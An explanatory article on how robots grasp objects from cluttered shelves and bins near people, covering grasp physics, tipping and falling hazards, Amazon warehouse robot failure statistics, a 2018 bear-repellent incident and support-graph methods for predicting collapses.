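# Robot grasping in cluttered spaces near people: hazards and how they are managed

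## What a robot does when it takes an object from a crowded space

Robotic grasping is the use of a mechanical hand, or gripper, to take hold of an object so that a robot can move it. Factories have used it for decades, mostly with identical parts that arrive in known positions. Grasping is harder in clutter, such as a full shelf, storage bin, kitchen cupboard or laid table, where objects stand so close together that reaching one risks touching, moving or unbalancing others. The object that someone asks the robot to take is the target object, and anything else the robot could disturb is a non-target object. Non-target objects can tip, slide, fall, break or spill, and a person may be standing close by when they do.

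A mug might sit in a full cupboard with a drinking glass slightly in front of it, a bowl pressed against its side and a small plate resting partly on its rim. A person would probably nudge the glass aside with the back of the hand, steady the plate and lift the mug out. A robot has to do this in stages, and at each stage it lacks some important information.

### From the first image to a closed gripper

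The stages are well documented for the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms that the company Willow Garage used for household tasks in the early 2010s. *Mobile Manipulation in Unstructured Environments*, by Chitta, Jones and colleagues, describes the whole sequence. Newer systems use neural networks for several of the steps, but they lack much the same facts.

The PR2 first measured the scene with laser scanners and stereo cameras. These produce a point cloud, a list of positions where the sensors detected a surface. Software deleted false points and points on the robot's own body, fitted a plane to find the shelf or table, and grouped the points above that plane into clusters, one per object. The grouping relies on gaps between objects, and Chitta and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle cluttered scenes. In the cupboard, the mug and the bowl touch, so the software could group them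 as a single odd-shaped object.

Cameras also record only the surfaces that face them, so the PR2's map of its surroundings had a category for unknown space, which no sensor had yet observed. This includes the back of the mug, the handle if it points away from the camera, and anything behind the mug. A point cloud also doesn't record how heavy an object is or how slippery its surface is, and it doesn't directly show that the mug is holding up the plate. This is a support relation, in which one object holds up another and removing the first lets the second fall.

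The robot then chooses a grasp, which is a position and orientation of the gripper relative to the object. For unfamiliar objects, the PR2 used rules of thumb. It lined its hand up with the object's main axes, approached from above or from the side, and looked for parts that would fit between its fingers. For familiar objects, it used a database of household items. For each item, a simulator had run for more than four hours and stored about 600 workable grasps on average.

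Recognition could go wrong, however. In one case the cameras saw part of a cup, and the software proposed both a cup and a tennis-ball can. Chitta and colleagues dealt with this by collecting grasps for every candidate object and estimating how likely each grasp was to succeed across all of them. In simplified form, the estimate for a grasp *g* is a sum over the candidate objects *h*:

P(*g* succeeds) = Σ P(*h*) × P(*g* succeeds, if the object is *h*)

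Suppose, with invented numbers, that the object has a 60% chance of being a cup and a 40% chance of being a can. Grasping the handle might work 95% of the time on the cup and 10% of the time on the can, for an overall success rate of 61%. Grasping the body might work 80% of the time on either. The robot should grasp the body, even though the handle is the better choice if the object is a cup.

Next, to plan the reach, the software worked out joint angles that would put the gripper in place, then searched for a path by sampling arm positions at random and linking those that hit nothing. As the arm moved, the robot turned its head to watch it. If a new obstacle appeared on the path, the arm stopped, waited for the obstacle to clear, and planned a new route if it did not. This guards against hitting a person's hand in the cupboard, provided the cameras can see the hand, but an arm inside a cupboard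 blocks much of the view.

Small errors in vision and calibration remain when the gripper reaches the object, so the PR2 finished the grasp by touch. Each fingertip carried 22 pressure-sensitive cells. If a fingertip touched something unexpected on the way in, the hand backed up, shifted towards the contact and tried again. If one finger touched the object before the other, the arm moved with the closing gripper to avoid pushing the object out of the grasp. These corrections work well on an open table, but if the object is between a glass and a bowl, the sideways shift could push one of them.

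### Why a grasp holds

The PR2 had a parallel gripper, the most common design with fingers: two flat pads that close on an object from opposite sides. Friction does the lifting. The friction coefficient, written μ, is the largest sideways force a contact can resist before slipping, divided by the force that presses the surfaces together. If each pad presses with force *N*, the two pads can together hold up at most 2μ*N*. To hold an object of mass *m* still, the gripper needs

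2μ*N* ≥ *mg*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. An empty 350-gram mug weighs about 3.4 newtons. With μ = 0.5, each pad must press with at least 3.4 newtons. If the mug is wet and μ drops to 0.25, the minimum doubles to 6.9 newtons. If the mug is dry but holds 300 millilitres of tea, the minimum is about 6.4. The camera in front of the cupboard shows neither the water film nor the tea.

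A contact also slips when the force through it tilts too far from the perpendicular to the surface. The limit is the angle whose tangent is the coefficient of friction μ, or about 27 degrees for μ = 0.5. A two-finger grasp is therefore secure only when the line between the contacts is within that angle of the perpendicular at both of them. This is why the PR2's simulator favoured grasps in which both pads lay flat against the object.

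A grasp can satisfy both conditions and still let the object rotate. Gravity acts as if the whole weight sat at one point, the centre of mass. If the gripper holds the mug by its handle, with the centre of mass five centimetres to the side, the weight produces a turning force of about 0.17 newton-metres. Wide, soft pads may resist it. Hard, narrow ones may let the mug swing, and in a full cupboard it swings into the glass. (The centre of mass also decides when a standing object tips over, a calculation that belongs with the list of hazards.)

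A suction gripper seals a soft cup against a surface and pumps out the air inside, so the higher pressure outside holds the two together. The holding force is the pressure difference multiplied by the sealed area. A cup three centimetres across with a pressure difference of 50 kilopascals holds about 35 newtons, roughly ten times the weight of the mug. Suction needs only one exposed patch of surface, which helps in clutter because no finger has to fit between the target and its neighbours. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) credits the Amazon Picking Challenge, a contest in taking retail goods from warehouse shelves, with showing how much suction simplifies the choice of where to grasp. Amazon's Robin arm, which lifts parcels off a crowded conveyor belt, has eight cups that switch on separately, according to *Pick Planning Strategies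 for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (2023).

Suction fails where the seal leaks, as on netting, loose fabric or a tightly curved surface. No single gripper suits every object, and *DoraPicker* (2016) describes three that were designed for a system whose prototype entered the 2015 contest.

### Lifting, carrying and putting down

Lifting an object is the first test of the robot's guesses about its weight and friction. The robot can crush a soft object by gripping too hard or drop it by gripping too loosely. The PR2 used its fingertip sensors and an accelerometer in the gripper to detect slipping, and squeezed harder when slipping began. Lifting an object also removes support from anything resting on it. The PR2's planner could treat the plate on the mug's rim as an obstacle, but the system that Chitta and colleagues describe did not calculate where the plate would go once the mug was lifted.

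While carrying a full mug, the robot must keep it upright. The PR2's planner did this by limiting how far the hand could tilt, but somebody had to specify the limit, which required knowing that the mug held liquid. When placing an object, the gripper released it once the sensors detected contact with the table. Without that signal, a robot with a slightly wrong estimate of the table's height either drops the mug or keeps pushing it down against the table.

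### When no path is free of contact

The PR2's planner forbade all contact between the arm and its surroundings. Chitta and colleagues sensibly explain that, for most robots, any contact can cause damage. The rule works for a table with a few objects on it, but in a full cupboard it often rules out every way of reaching the object.

*Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing* (2013) points out that every added obstacle removes some of the paths that avoid contact, until there may be none left. *Tactile-Informed Action Primitives Mitigate Jamming in Dense Clutter* (2024) studies that case, in a space such as a cupboard where any successful reach must disturb the arrangement and objects can jam against each other or the walls. If the planner treats unknown space as solid, even fewer paths remain, but if it treats that space as empty, the arm may hit whatever is hidden there.

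Even when the arm has a clear route to the mug, the gripper can hit a neighbouring object in the last few centimetres. The arm can bend its route around a glass, but the gripper must open and close right at the mug. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) traces collisions to this final motion and has the robot approach from the direction farthest from the neighbouring obstacle. That helps as long as one side of the target is open, which may not be true of the mug between the glass and the bowl.

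The robot has to distinguish harmless contact from harmful contact. *IMPACT* (2025) describes a planner that does this in advance, based on the kind of object. It uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to look for paths whose contacts are "semantically acceptable". Such a planner would let the arm brush a folded towel but not a wine glass. *Going In Blind* (2022) describes a method that works during the motion. It uses touch sensors on surfaces such as the back of the hand to tell movable objects from immovable ones, and sliding, which is usually safe, from tipping, which is not. The two approaches complement each other. A camera may show that an object is glass before the arm gets near it, but without touching the object, it is hard to tell whether it will move when pushed.

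Many industrial robots cannot make the second distinction. Aaron Parness, a director of applied science at Amazon, said that such machines have tended to "either emergency stop or smash through" when they make unexpected contact. Separate limits on force and pressure apply to contact with a person.

Robotics researchers call tasks like this contact-rich manipulation, meaning that the robot must touch, push or slide things to succeed. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for tasks with sustained contact in which motion and force depend on each other. It excludes simple pick-and-place because the contacts stay fixed once the gripper has closed. Taking a lone mug from a table therefore doesn't qualify, but taking one from a packed cupboard fits the definition much better, since the arm may press against neighbouring objects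 throughout the reach.

### Calculated and learned behaviour

Model-based methods, such as the PR2's path planner, choose actions by calculating with explicit equations of geometry, friction and motion. Engineers can inspect such a method and sometimes prove that it respects a limit, but the proof holds only as far as the model is accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that models of contact are often inaccurate or hard to obtain. Calculating a push on the mug, for example, requires a friction coefficient that nobody has measured. The equations also change abruptly when a resting object starts to slide, and a small position error against a stiff surface produces a large force.

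A learned method gets its behaviour from data, which may come from human demonstrations, past work or the robot's own trial and error. Its core is usually a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The policy is often a trained neural network. Many working systems learn only one part of the job. Robin's engineers first tried rules such as taking the largest or the highest parcel first, but a large parcel may have a small one lying on it, and the highest point may be the corner of a parcel that is otherwise buried. They then trained a model on past picks to predict which attempt would succeed. According to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese business-news report, the success rate rose from 92.28% to 93.73%. With about 1.16 million picks for each method, that meant roughly 16,600 fewer failures. However, learning by trial and error can break things, and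 a policy may behave badly in scenes unlike its training data.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Someone could tell the robot to fetch the blue mug and leave the glasses alone, without programming it for either object. But a robot can understand the instruction and handle objects too roughly. Zhang and colleagues report that these models still misjudge limits on force and location, and that there are few recordings of failures and near misses from which they might learn. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, add that an early mistake, such as misreading the scene, can go unnoticed until it causes damage in a later contact. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a robot had to empty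 a bin of 30 loosely piled bags, one at a time, with a minute for each. Its most common failures included grabbing several bags at once and dropping one outside the box.

### Where such robots work in late 2026

Most robots in use still do something simpler. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots at around 5 million, mainly single-purpose machines that repeat one task. Picking from clutter is furthest along in warehouses. Amazon has more than a million robots, and *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the business professor Brad Greenwood as saying that automation used to happen away from workers and now happens physically close to them. Only a few thousand of Amazon's robots are arms that handle goods, 虎嗅网 reports, though the company expects to more than double that number during 2026.

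The industrial setting most like a full cupboard is the fabric storage pod. Amazon describes it as a set of cubbyholes, open only at the front, with mixed items stacked behind elastic bands. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report that their robot put items into such pods more than 500,000 times. Taking items out has gone less smoothly. Citing the team's paper, 虎嗅网 reports that Amazon's Vulcan picking robots received 6,561 requests between January and March 2025, attempted 5,157 extractions and completed 4,690, which is 90.9% of attempts but only 71.5% of requests. About 19% of requests went to human workers because the robot could not deal with the band or found no low-risk pick. Declining a pick protects the goods, but another robot must then carry the whole pod to a person, which can add to congestion on the floor.

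In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. By February 2026, the company no longer used it in operations, according to an update to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025).

Home robots are at a much earlier stage. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to the Russian magazine article *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026). NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) argues that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

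## Listing what can fall, tip or break, and how often it does

A robot that reaches for a mug in a full cupboard can do damage even if its grasp is perfect. Its knuckles may knock over a glass in front. If the mug was holding up the edge of a plate, the plate may slide down and hit a bowl. Before engineers can prevent such events, they have to list them, with the cause of each and a sign that a camera or force sensor could detect in time.

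| Hazard | Usual cause | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tipping | A push high on the object, or a push while something blocks its base | One edge of the base lifts, and the top moves farther than the bottom |
| Sliding off an edge | A push towards the edge, or friction with the target as it leaves | A non-target object moves along with the target, or its centre of mass nears the edge |
| Collapse | The robot removes something that other objects rest on or lean against | Neighbours shift as soon as the target does |
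| Dropping | A weak grip or seal, a blocked placement, or acceleration that breaks the grip | Slip at the fingertips, or a loss of vacuum in the suction cup |
| Crushing or piercing | Too much grip force, or a tool pressing on an object that cannot move away | Force keeps rising after the object has stopped moving |
| Spilling | Tilting, squeezing or jerking an open or badly closed container | The container leans, or its weight shifts in the hand |
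| Chain of impacts | One moving object strikes another or knocks away its support | Several objects move at once |

Some of these signs leave much more time to react than others. A leaning stack is visible before the arm moves, but a glass that has tipped past its balance point will be on its side in a fraction of a second.

Whether neighbouring objects fall depends partly on the direction of the pull. In *Vulcan Pick*, Park, Kulick and colleagues contrast Amazon's Vulcan picking robot, which pulls objects sideways off a shelf, with robots that lift them straight up out of a box. In a box, gravity tends to hold the neighbours down as the target leaves. On a shelf, friction can drag a neighbour out with the target, and a small vibration can bring down a barely balanced object, even if the robot holds the target securely throughout. A second arm can steady a neighbour during the pull, an approach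 that succeeded in up to 81.3% of real extractions in *Bimanual Shelf Picking Planner Based on Collapse Prediction* (2021).

A disturbance that breaks nothing can still cause trouble later, because the robot plans its next move using object positions that are now wrong. *OPA-Pack* (2025) describes a robot that packs objects into a container. After placement, 11% of the objects shifted sideways by more than two centimetres, and in 4% of the real-world trials an error in an object's estimated position caused a collision. The robot rescanned the container after a shift, which limited the later effects. A glass with a seven-centimetre base at the front of a shelf normally falls after moving 3.5 centimetres, when its centre of mass passes the edge, so a two-centimetre shift that would be harmless in the middle of the shelf uses up more than half of that margin.

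Laboratory trials can easily miss cases where one failure leads to another. In the bag-packing trial described in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, the experimenters removed the bag after each attempt, whether or not the robot had packed it. This is a reasonable way to get through a bin of 30 bags, but it also removes any bag from a failed attempt that might have obstructed the next one.

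### When a push topples an object

Whether a pushed object slides or tips depends mainly on where the robot touches it. Suppose a finger pushes horizontally, at height *h*, on an object of mass *m* whose base has width *b* in the direction of the push. The object stands on a flat shelf with friction coefficient μ, and its centre of mass is above the middle of the base.

The object slides when the pushing force *F* overcomes friction, which happens at

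*F* = μ*mg*

The same push also tries to rotate the object about the bottom edge on the far side. Its turning effect is *Fh*. The object's weight resists with a turning effect of *mg* × *b*/2, since the weight acts half a base width from that edge. The object therefore starts to tip at

*F* = *mgb* / 2*h*

As the finger pushes harder, the object does whichever needs less force. It tips instead of sliding if *mgb*/2*h* is smaller than μ*mg*, and rearranging gives the rule:

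*h* > *b* / 2μ

An object tips if it is pushed at a height greater than half its base width divided by the friction coefficient. For a drinking glass with a 7-centimetre base on a shelf with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the limit is 3.5 / 0.4 = 8.75 centimetres. A robot can push the glass aside below that height, but a knuckle that catches it near the rim will knock it over.

The mass cancels out, so a full glass and an empty one have the same limit, although the full one takes more force to move. The forces are small in either case. If the robot pushes a 400-gram glass 12 centimetres up, the glass begins to tip at about 1.1 newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple.

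More friction lowers the limit. On a slippery shelf with μ = 0.2 the limit is 17.5 centimetres, which is taller than most glasses, so the glass can only slide. On a rubber liner with μ = 0.8 it is about 4.4 centimetres. A non-slip mat, which someone may have added to protect the glasses, therefore makes them easier for a robot to topple. The limit also depends on the direction of the push, because *b* is the width along that direction. With μ = 0.4, a cereal box 20 centimetres wide and 6 deep has a limit of 25 centimetres when pushed along its width and 7.5 when pushed on its face.

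The height of the centre of mass determines how far an object can tilt before it falls over, although it does not appear in the rule. A tilting object drops back onto its base if the robot stops before the centre of mass passes over the far edge. An object with a 7-centimetre base and a centre of mass 7 centimetres up can tilt about 27 degrees before it falls. If the centre of mass is 12 centimetres up, as in a tall bottle, the limit is about 16 degrees.

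The calculation assumes a slow push and a clear path for the object to slide along, but clutter often blocks that path. If the foot of the glass meets the rim of a plate or a raised lip on the shelf, it cannot slide, and even a fairly low push can tip it. A fast knock can also topple an object that a slow push at the same height would only move. The rule is therefore more reliable for identifying dangerous pushes than for confirming that a push is safe.

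### What a falling object can do

If air resistance is negligible, an object of mass *m* that falls from height *H* reaches the floor with energy *mgH* and a speed equal to the square root of 2*gH*. A one-kilogram jar that falls 1.5 metres lands with 1 × 9.8 × 1.5 = 14.7 joules, at 5.4 metres per second. The fall takes about 0.55 seconds, so a person has very little time to notice it and move a foot.

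The injury depends on the stopping distance and the contact area as well as the energy. The average force of an impact is roughly the energy divided by the distance over which the object stops. If the jar hits bone and stops within five millimetres, the force averages about 2,900 newtons. A soft package of the same weight that crumples by five centimetres produces about 290 newtons. The corner of a box concentrates the force on a smaller area than its flat side does.

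For scale, the European standard for industrial helmets, EN 397, tests them with a 5-kilogram striker that falls one metre, an impact of 49 joules. Toecaps in safety shoes that meet ISO 20345 must withstand 200 joules. The jar's impact energy is well below both figures, which is reassuring in a warehouse where people wear such shoes, but much less so in a kitchen where people don't.

Items that fall from high warehouse shelves also land with more energy. The highest compartments in Amazon's storage pods are about 2.4 metres up, according to 虎嗅网, and the picking robot that Park and colleagues describe handles items of up to 2.27 kilograms. An item of that weight falling from that height would land with about 53 joules. Amazon's software for filling the pods has a rule against putting heavy items high up, which reduces the danger.

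Whether a falling object breaks depends on its material, its packaging and what it lands on, so counts of real falls are more useful than a formula. Amazon has published some of these counts.

### How Amazon's Stow robot makes room in a full bin

Amazon's Stow robot puts goods into the fabric pods. Stowing involves much the same hazards as picking, because the robot has to push into a compartment that is nearly full. Each compartment, or bin, has elastic bands and a lip about 2.5 centimetres high along its bottom edge. Hudson and colleagues designed the robot to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse, at 300 items an hour.

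A person first checks each item for damage and keeps out unsuitable goods, such as liquids. Up to 32 items then wait in a rack beside the robot. When the pod arrives, stereo cameras photograph it, and neural networks estimate where the items behind the bands are. Software uses these estimates to calculate how much room the robot could make in each bin by pressing the contents together, then matches a waiting item to a suitable bin.

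The robot's hand has two flat paddles with a conveyor belt built into each. The paddles grip the item with a force of 80 newtons, and the belts then roll it forwards into the bin, so the paddles can stay outside. A thin aluminium plank extends from the same hand to move whatever is already in the bin. A sensor at the base of the plank measures force and torque in every direction. Meanwhile, a separate arm pulls the elastic bands out of the way with a hook.

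If there is already a gap, the robot inserts the item directly or lays it flat in the free space. Otherwise, it slides the plank between the bin wall and the nearest item, then sweeps the contents sideways. When an item stands against the wall, the robot works the plank down from above it or first pushes the item deeper into the bin.

During a sweep, the controller regulates the plank's sideways force rather than the distance it moves. The plank follows a planned path in the other directions so that it doesn't scrape the shelf or twist. If the contents stop giving way, the plank slows and stops instead of pressing harder. The distance it has moved also lets the robot measure the space directly, which cameras cannot do for a bag of clothes that might squash to half its width.

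Hudson and colleagues have the robot make several checks after the sweep. It compares the gap it has made with the width of the item in its hand, and abandons the placement if the gap is too small. During the insertion it checks for a stalled conveyor belt, and for paddles that have stayed open when the item should have left them. In either case it can run the belts backwards, pull the item back into the hand and return it to the rack. These checks let the robot attempt tight placements that would otherwise be too risky, because a failed attempt usually wastes only time.

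### What happened in 100,000 attempts

Amazon ran the robot in a working warehouse, and human observers labelled the outcome of 100,000 attempts. They labelled an attempt a success only if the item went into the bin correctly, with nothing damaged and nothing on the floor. An attempt was "unproductive" if the robot failed to place the item but kept hold of it, and a defect if somebody would have to put something right.

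| Outcome | All attempts | Direct inserts and stacking | Sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 85.86% | 90.72% | 66.67% |
| Unproductive | 9.31% | 5.68% | 23.66% |
| Defect | 4.83% | 3.60% | 9.68% |

Most of the defects were falls. In 3.77% of attempts, either the new item or one already in the pod fell to the floor, which Amazon calls "amnesty". The robot damaged goods in 0.24% of attempts. The remaining defects, in 0.82% of attempts, were problems such as an item sticking out of its bin, which could cause a fall when the pod moves.

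These outcomes are worth keeping separate because their consequences differ so much. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) makes this point about a robot that picks goods out of open containers. If the item stays in the container undamaged, the robot can try again. If it falls to the ground, a person may have to fetch it, or it may get in the way of nearby robots. A test of about 17,000 picks suggested that a model trained to predict which picks would succeed could cut dropped items by 41% compared with the older method. This is a relative reduction, so it doesn't show how many items fell.

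The robots in Stow stowed 224 items an hour on average in March 2025, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. If the rates in the annotated sample applied at that speed, each robot would drop about ten items on the floor every hour and damage one roughly every hour and a half.

Sweeps made up about a fifth of the attempts but two-fifths of the defects. Hudson and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the difficulty of manipulation with a lot of contact. The sweeps also faced harder bins, because the planning software used direct inserts wherever it could and kept sweeps for bins without a ready gap. Both factors probably contributed, and a fair comparison would need to test both methods on equally full bins.

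### Why items fell or broke

The elastic bands were the most common single cause of falls. A band could catch the item and fling it back out. In 4.8% of attempts, the hook missed a band or left one overlapping the opening, and these attempts accounted for 19% of the falls. Those figures imply that about 15% of attempts with a band in the way ended with an item on the floor, compared with about 3% of the others.

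The robot could often detect the overlap but carried on to save time. It had already spent most of the cycle fetching the item, the insertion would take only another one to four seconds, and 60% of such attempts still succeeded. Carrying on makes sense if a failure only wastes time, but much less if it drops something from above head height. Hudson and colleagues write that this behaviour has to change as Amazon uses more of the robots, and they were developing a model for deciding when to abort.

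Many other falls happened because the checks missed a problem. A soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid along the edge instead of going in. The toy squashed so easily that the force sensors registered little resistance. Items two millimetres thick or less are a similar problem because the paddles flex enough to hide whether the item has left them. Hudson and colleagues conclude that the robot probably needs a camera to monitor the insertion as well as force sensors.

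Hitting the floor was also the main cause of damage, accounting for more than a quarter of the 244 cases. In another 14%, a book's pages caught on a neighbouring object and folded back. In 10%, the paddles crushed lightweight boxes because they gripped everything with the same 80 newtons of force. A lighter grip for lighter items would probably prevent most of that. The plank pushed items already in the bin with a controlled force and directly damaged them in only 6% of cases, or about 15 times in 100,000 attempts.

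If about 3,800 items fell and a little over 60 broke on the floor, around one fall in sixty caused recorded damage. That is surprisingly low for drops from shelves up to 2.5 metres high, but these were mostly packaged goods, many would have fallen from lower shelves, and a person had already removed the liquids. The rate would probably be higher for glasses falling on a tiled kitchen floor.

Amazon's public description of Vulcan, the family of robots that includes Stow, says the robot "can stop short of doing any damage" because it measures how hard it is pushing. The force sensing seems to work for objects that the plank touches, but it cannot protect an item that has already left the hand.

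### Results for taking items out

Park and colleagues sort the failures among the picking robot's 5,157 attempted extractions by type. The most common failure, which was harmless, was that the item stayed in the bin (308 cases). More than one item came out in 121 cases (2.3% of attempts). The robot took the wrong item 16 times, dropped something outside its conveyor 20 times and damaged something 7 times.

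The rate of drops outside the conveyor is about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of Stow's rate for items on the floor. Much of the difference is probably due to simple hardware, since catching an object is often easier than making sure it never falls. A conveyor rises to just below the bin, and a folding metal plate closes the gap between them, so whatever comes out lands on the belt after a short drop. A neighbouring item that friction drags out of the bin will usually land there too, and the observers would then count it as an extra item rather than a fall. The two rates also come from different tasks, and the picking robot rejected many requests that looked risky.

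Some items still bounced off the conveyor, mainly when it was too low or the robot pulled too fast. The worst damage came from the arm that opens the bands. It pulls with up to 70 newtons, and its hook often crushed items in its path. Once, an item fell out while the robot was opening the bands of an adjacent bin. A planner that considers only the target's bin would not have counted that item as at risk.

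While the picking robot works, its camera tracks every item in the bin ten times a second. If an item other than the target is about to cross the front of the bin, the robot pauses and puts the items back. It also plans a new grasp if the target moves or the suction fails. Park and colleagues calculate that these corrections raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

Amazon has since expanded the programme. When a pilot with six Stow robots in Spokane, Washington, ended, Amazon wrote that it had led to a trial of 30 more in the same building, and that the company planned to leave containers of fluid and the fullest bins to people. Scott Dresser, a vice-president at Amazon's robotics division, expects wider use of Vulcan in 2027. Amazon does not appear to have published newer drop or damage rates, and 虎嗅网 still relied on the picking results from early 2025 when it reviewed the company's robots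 in October 2026.

### The punctured can of bear repellent

None of the Amazon counts includes an injury, but a damaged object has hurt people in one of the company's warehouses. On 5 December 2018, a can of bear repellent, a strong form of pepper spray, released its contents in a warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey. Fortune (2018) reported that the first emergency call came at 8:50 a.m. and employees were back at work by about 10:30. Ambulances took 24 workers, one in critical condition, to five hospitals, and medical staff treated about 30 more at the warehouse. Most had trouble breathing or burning in the eyes or throat, the Associated Press reported (*U.S. reviewing robot accident that injured Amazon workers*, 2018).

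An accident with a can of bear repellent put Amazon workers in hospital. News reports widely attributed it to a robot, but the evidence for that is weaker than the headlines suggest. Officials first thought the can had fallen off a shelf, but later found that an automated machine had punctured it, according to Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 12072018* (2018). The Irish Times' *Amazon workers hospitalised after robot sets off bear repellent* combines the two accounts, citing local media reports that the can fell and a machine then punctured it.

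No one publicly identified the machine. The official finding, quoted in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018), refers only to "an automated machine". Amazon confirmed that a "damaged aerosol can" had released the fumes, but a spokesperson declined to say how it was damaged, according to Fox Business' *Amazon bear repellent accident this week wasn’t its first*. A shelf-carrying robot could have driven over the can, or a conveyor could have crushed it, so the case cannot count as evidence about robotic grasping.

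A robot could realistically drive over a can, because one had already run over a can of bear repellent in Haslet, Texas, in 2015. The journalist Jessica Bruder found that accident in public records, according to a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. The article also mentions a can that ruptured at an Amazon warehouse in Indiana earlier in 2018, apparently because a person dropped it.

The contents of the can in New Jersey left more than 50 people needing treatment. The can weighed about 255 grams, so a fall of 1.5 metres would have given it less than 4 joules of energy on landing, about a quarter of the energy of the one-kilogram jar. Software that ranked the objects on a shelf by weight and height would have placed the can near the bottom of its list. The software would also have needed data on the can's contents to rank it correctly.

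## Predicting what will move when one object is taken

Before a robot takes a mug that is holding up a plate, it has to work out which objects depend on the mug for support. It can then move those objects first, hold them in place, or pull the mug out along a path that disturbs them less.

Software can predict what will move by working out from the objects' shapes which ones support which. It can also rebuild the scene in a physics simulator and remove the object there first, or use a neural network trained on thousands of simulated collapses to predict what will fall.

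### Support graphs

A support graph uses arrows to show which objects in a scene support others. Each arrow runs from a supporting object to one that would move without it. In *Extraction of Physically Plausible Support Relations* (2018), Kartmann, Paus and colleagues build such a graph from depth images without knowing any object's weight or friction.

The software combines several views into a point cloud, divides it into objects, and fits a box, cylinder or sphere to each one. It can fit a box after seeing only two of its faces, which helps in a pile, where the other faces are usually hidden. To find contacts, it enlarges every shape by 10 millimetres to allow for measurement errors, and treats shapes that then meet as touching.

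For each touching pair, the software places a plane between the two objects. The object above the plane presses on the one below, so the software draws an arrow from the lower object to the upper one. If the plane is within 10 degrees of vertical, as it is between two books standing side by side, geometry alone doesn't show which book is leaning on the other. Kartmann and colleagues recommend assuming that neither book leans on the other.

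So far, every arrow points upwards, but an upper object can also hold a lower one in place, like a paperweight on a ruler that sticks out over the edge of a desk. The software looks at each object from above and measures how much of its outline lies over its supports, including any gap between them. If less than 70% does, the software adds an arrow to it from the object on top and marks the arrow as uncertain. A box with evenly distributed contents stays put if a little over half its length is supported, so the 70% threshold leaves a margin for a box that is heavier at the unsupported end.

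### Four objects on a shelf

Suppose a chopping board lies on a storage box on a shelf, with 12 centimetres of its length over the box and 18 sticking out. A tin of tomatoes stands on the board, directly above the box, and a spice jar stands on the tin. Somebody asks the robot for the tin.

| If the robot removes | This may fall | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| The box | The board | The board rests on the box |
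| The board | The tin | The tin rests on the board |
| The tin | The jar | The jar rests on the tin |
| The tin | The board (uncertain) | The box supports only 40% of the board |

Nothing depends on the jar, so the robot can take it first. The tin is then clear, but the board may still tip when the robot lifts the tin. The robot can't remove the board first because the tin is standing on it. For a robot with one arm, the graph contains no order of removal that is certain to be safe.

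Whether the board would fall depends on the weights. Say the board weighs 500 grams, evenly distributed, and its centre of mass is 3 centimetres beyond the edge of the box. Its weight then has a turning effect of 0.5 × 9.8 × 0.03, or about 0.15 newton-metres. If the tin weighs 400 grams and its centre is 6 centimetres inside the edge, its weight has an opposing turning effect of 0.4 × 9.8 × 0.06, or about 0.24 newton-metres. The tin's effect is larger, so the board stays steady until the tin is removed, and then it tips.

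The method can fail when the tin is lighter. A 200-gram tin contributes only 0.12 newton-metres, too little to hold the board down. A 100-gram jar on top of the tin adds 0.06, just enough to keep the board in place. The board therefore tips if the robot takes the jar first, even though working from the top down seems the obvious precaution. The graph has no arrow from the jar to the board because the software looks for this kind of support only between objects that touch.

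### Steadying an object with a second hand

Kartmann and colleagues deal with uncertain arrows by using both hands of ARMAR-III, a humanoid robot. One hand lifts the target while the other waits where it can catch or steady the object that might fall. A sensor in the second hand's wrist measures force. The software compares the typical reading over the last 0.3 seconds with the typical reading over the last three seconds, and a sudden increase means that the object has landed on the hand. If there is no increase, the arrow was wrong and the software deletes it.

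In one test, the robot lifted a box of coffee filters off a container. The experimenters moved weights inside the container so that it sometimes fell without the box on top and sometimes stayed in place. The robot caught the container when it fell and correctly detected when it didn't. A second test, in which the robot pushed an object, gave the same result. Both were demonstrations on purpose-built scenes, without a count of successes and failures.

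The graphs were tested more thoroughly, on 14 scenes, four of them simulated. Without the 70% test, 98% of the arrows were correct on average, but the software found only 87% of the real support relations. With the 70% test, both figures were 93%. When the software also assumed that objects standing side by side support each other, it found 99% of the relations, but only 79% of its arrows were correct.

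Kartmann and colleagues prefer the balanced setting. The more cautious setting may be better for a shelf of glasses, since a false arrow only leads to an unnecessary removal, while a missing one may lead to a broken glass.

Most of the remaining errors came from hidden surfaces. When one object hides part of another, the shape fitted to the partly hidden object is too small. In the most crowded scene, some boxes appeared to float because the software had missed the contact beneath them. Soft objects would probably be harder still. A bag of clothes, for example, has no fixed shape to fit, and it can sag into the space left when a neighbouring object is removed.

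### Simulating the removal

A simulator can predict effects that pass through several objects, such as the spice jar holding down the board, if the simulated weights are roughly right. *Collapse and Collision Aware Grasping for Cluttered Shelf Picking* (Pathak and Muthusamy, 2025) applies this approach to cardboard boxes. A camera takes one colour image and one depth image. A neural network outlines each box, and software places matching boxes on a simulated shelf.

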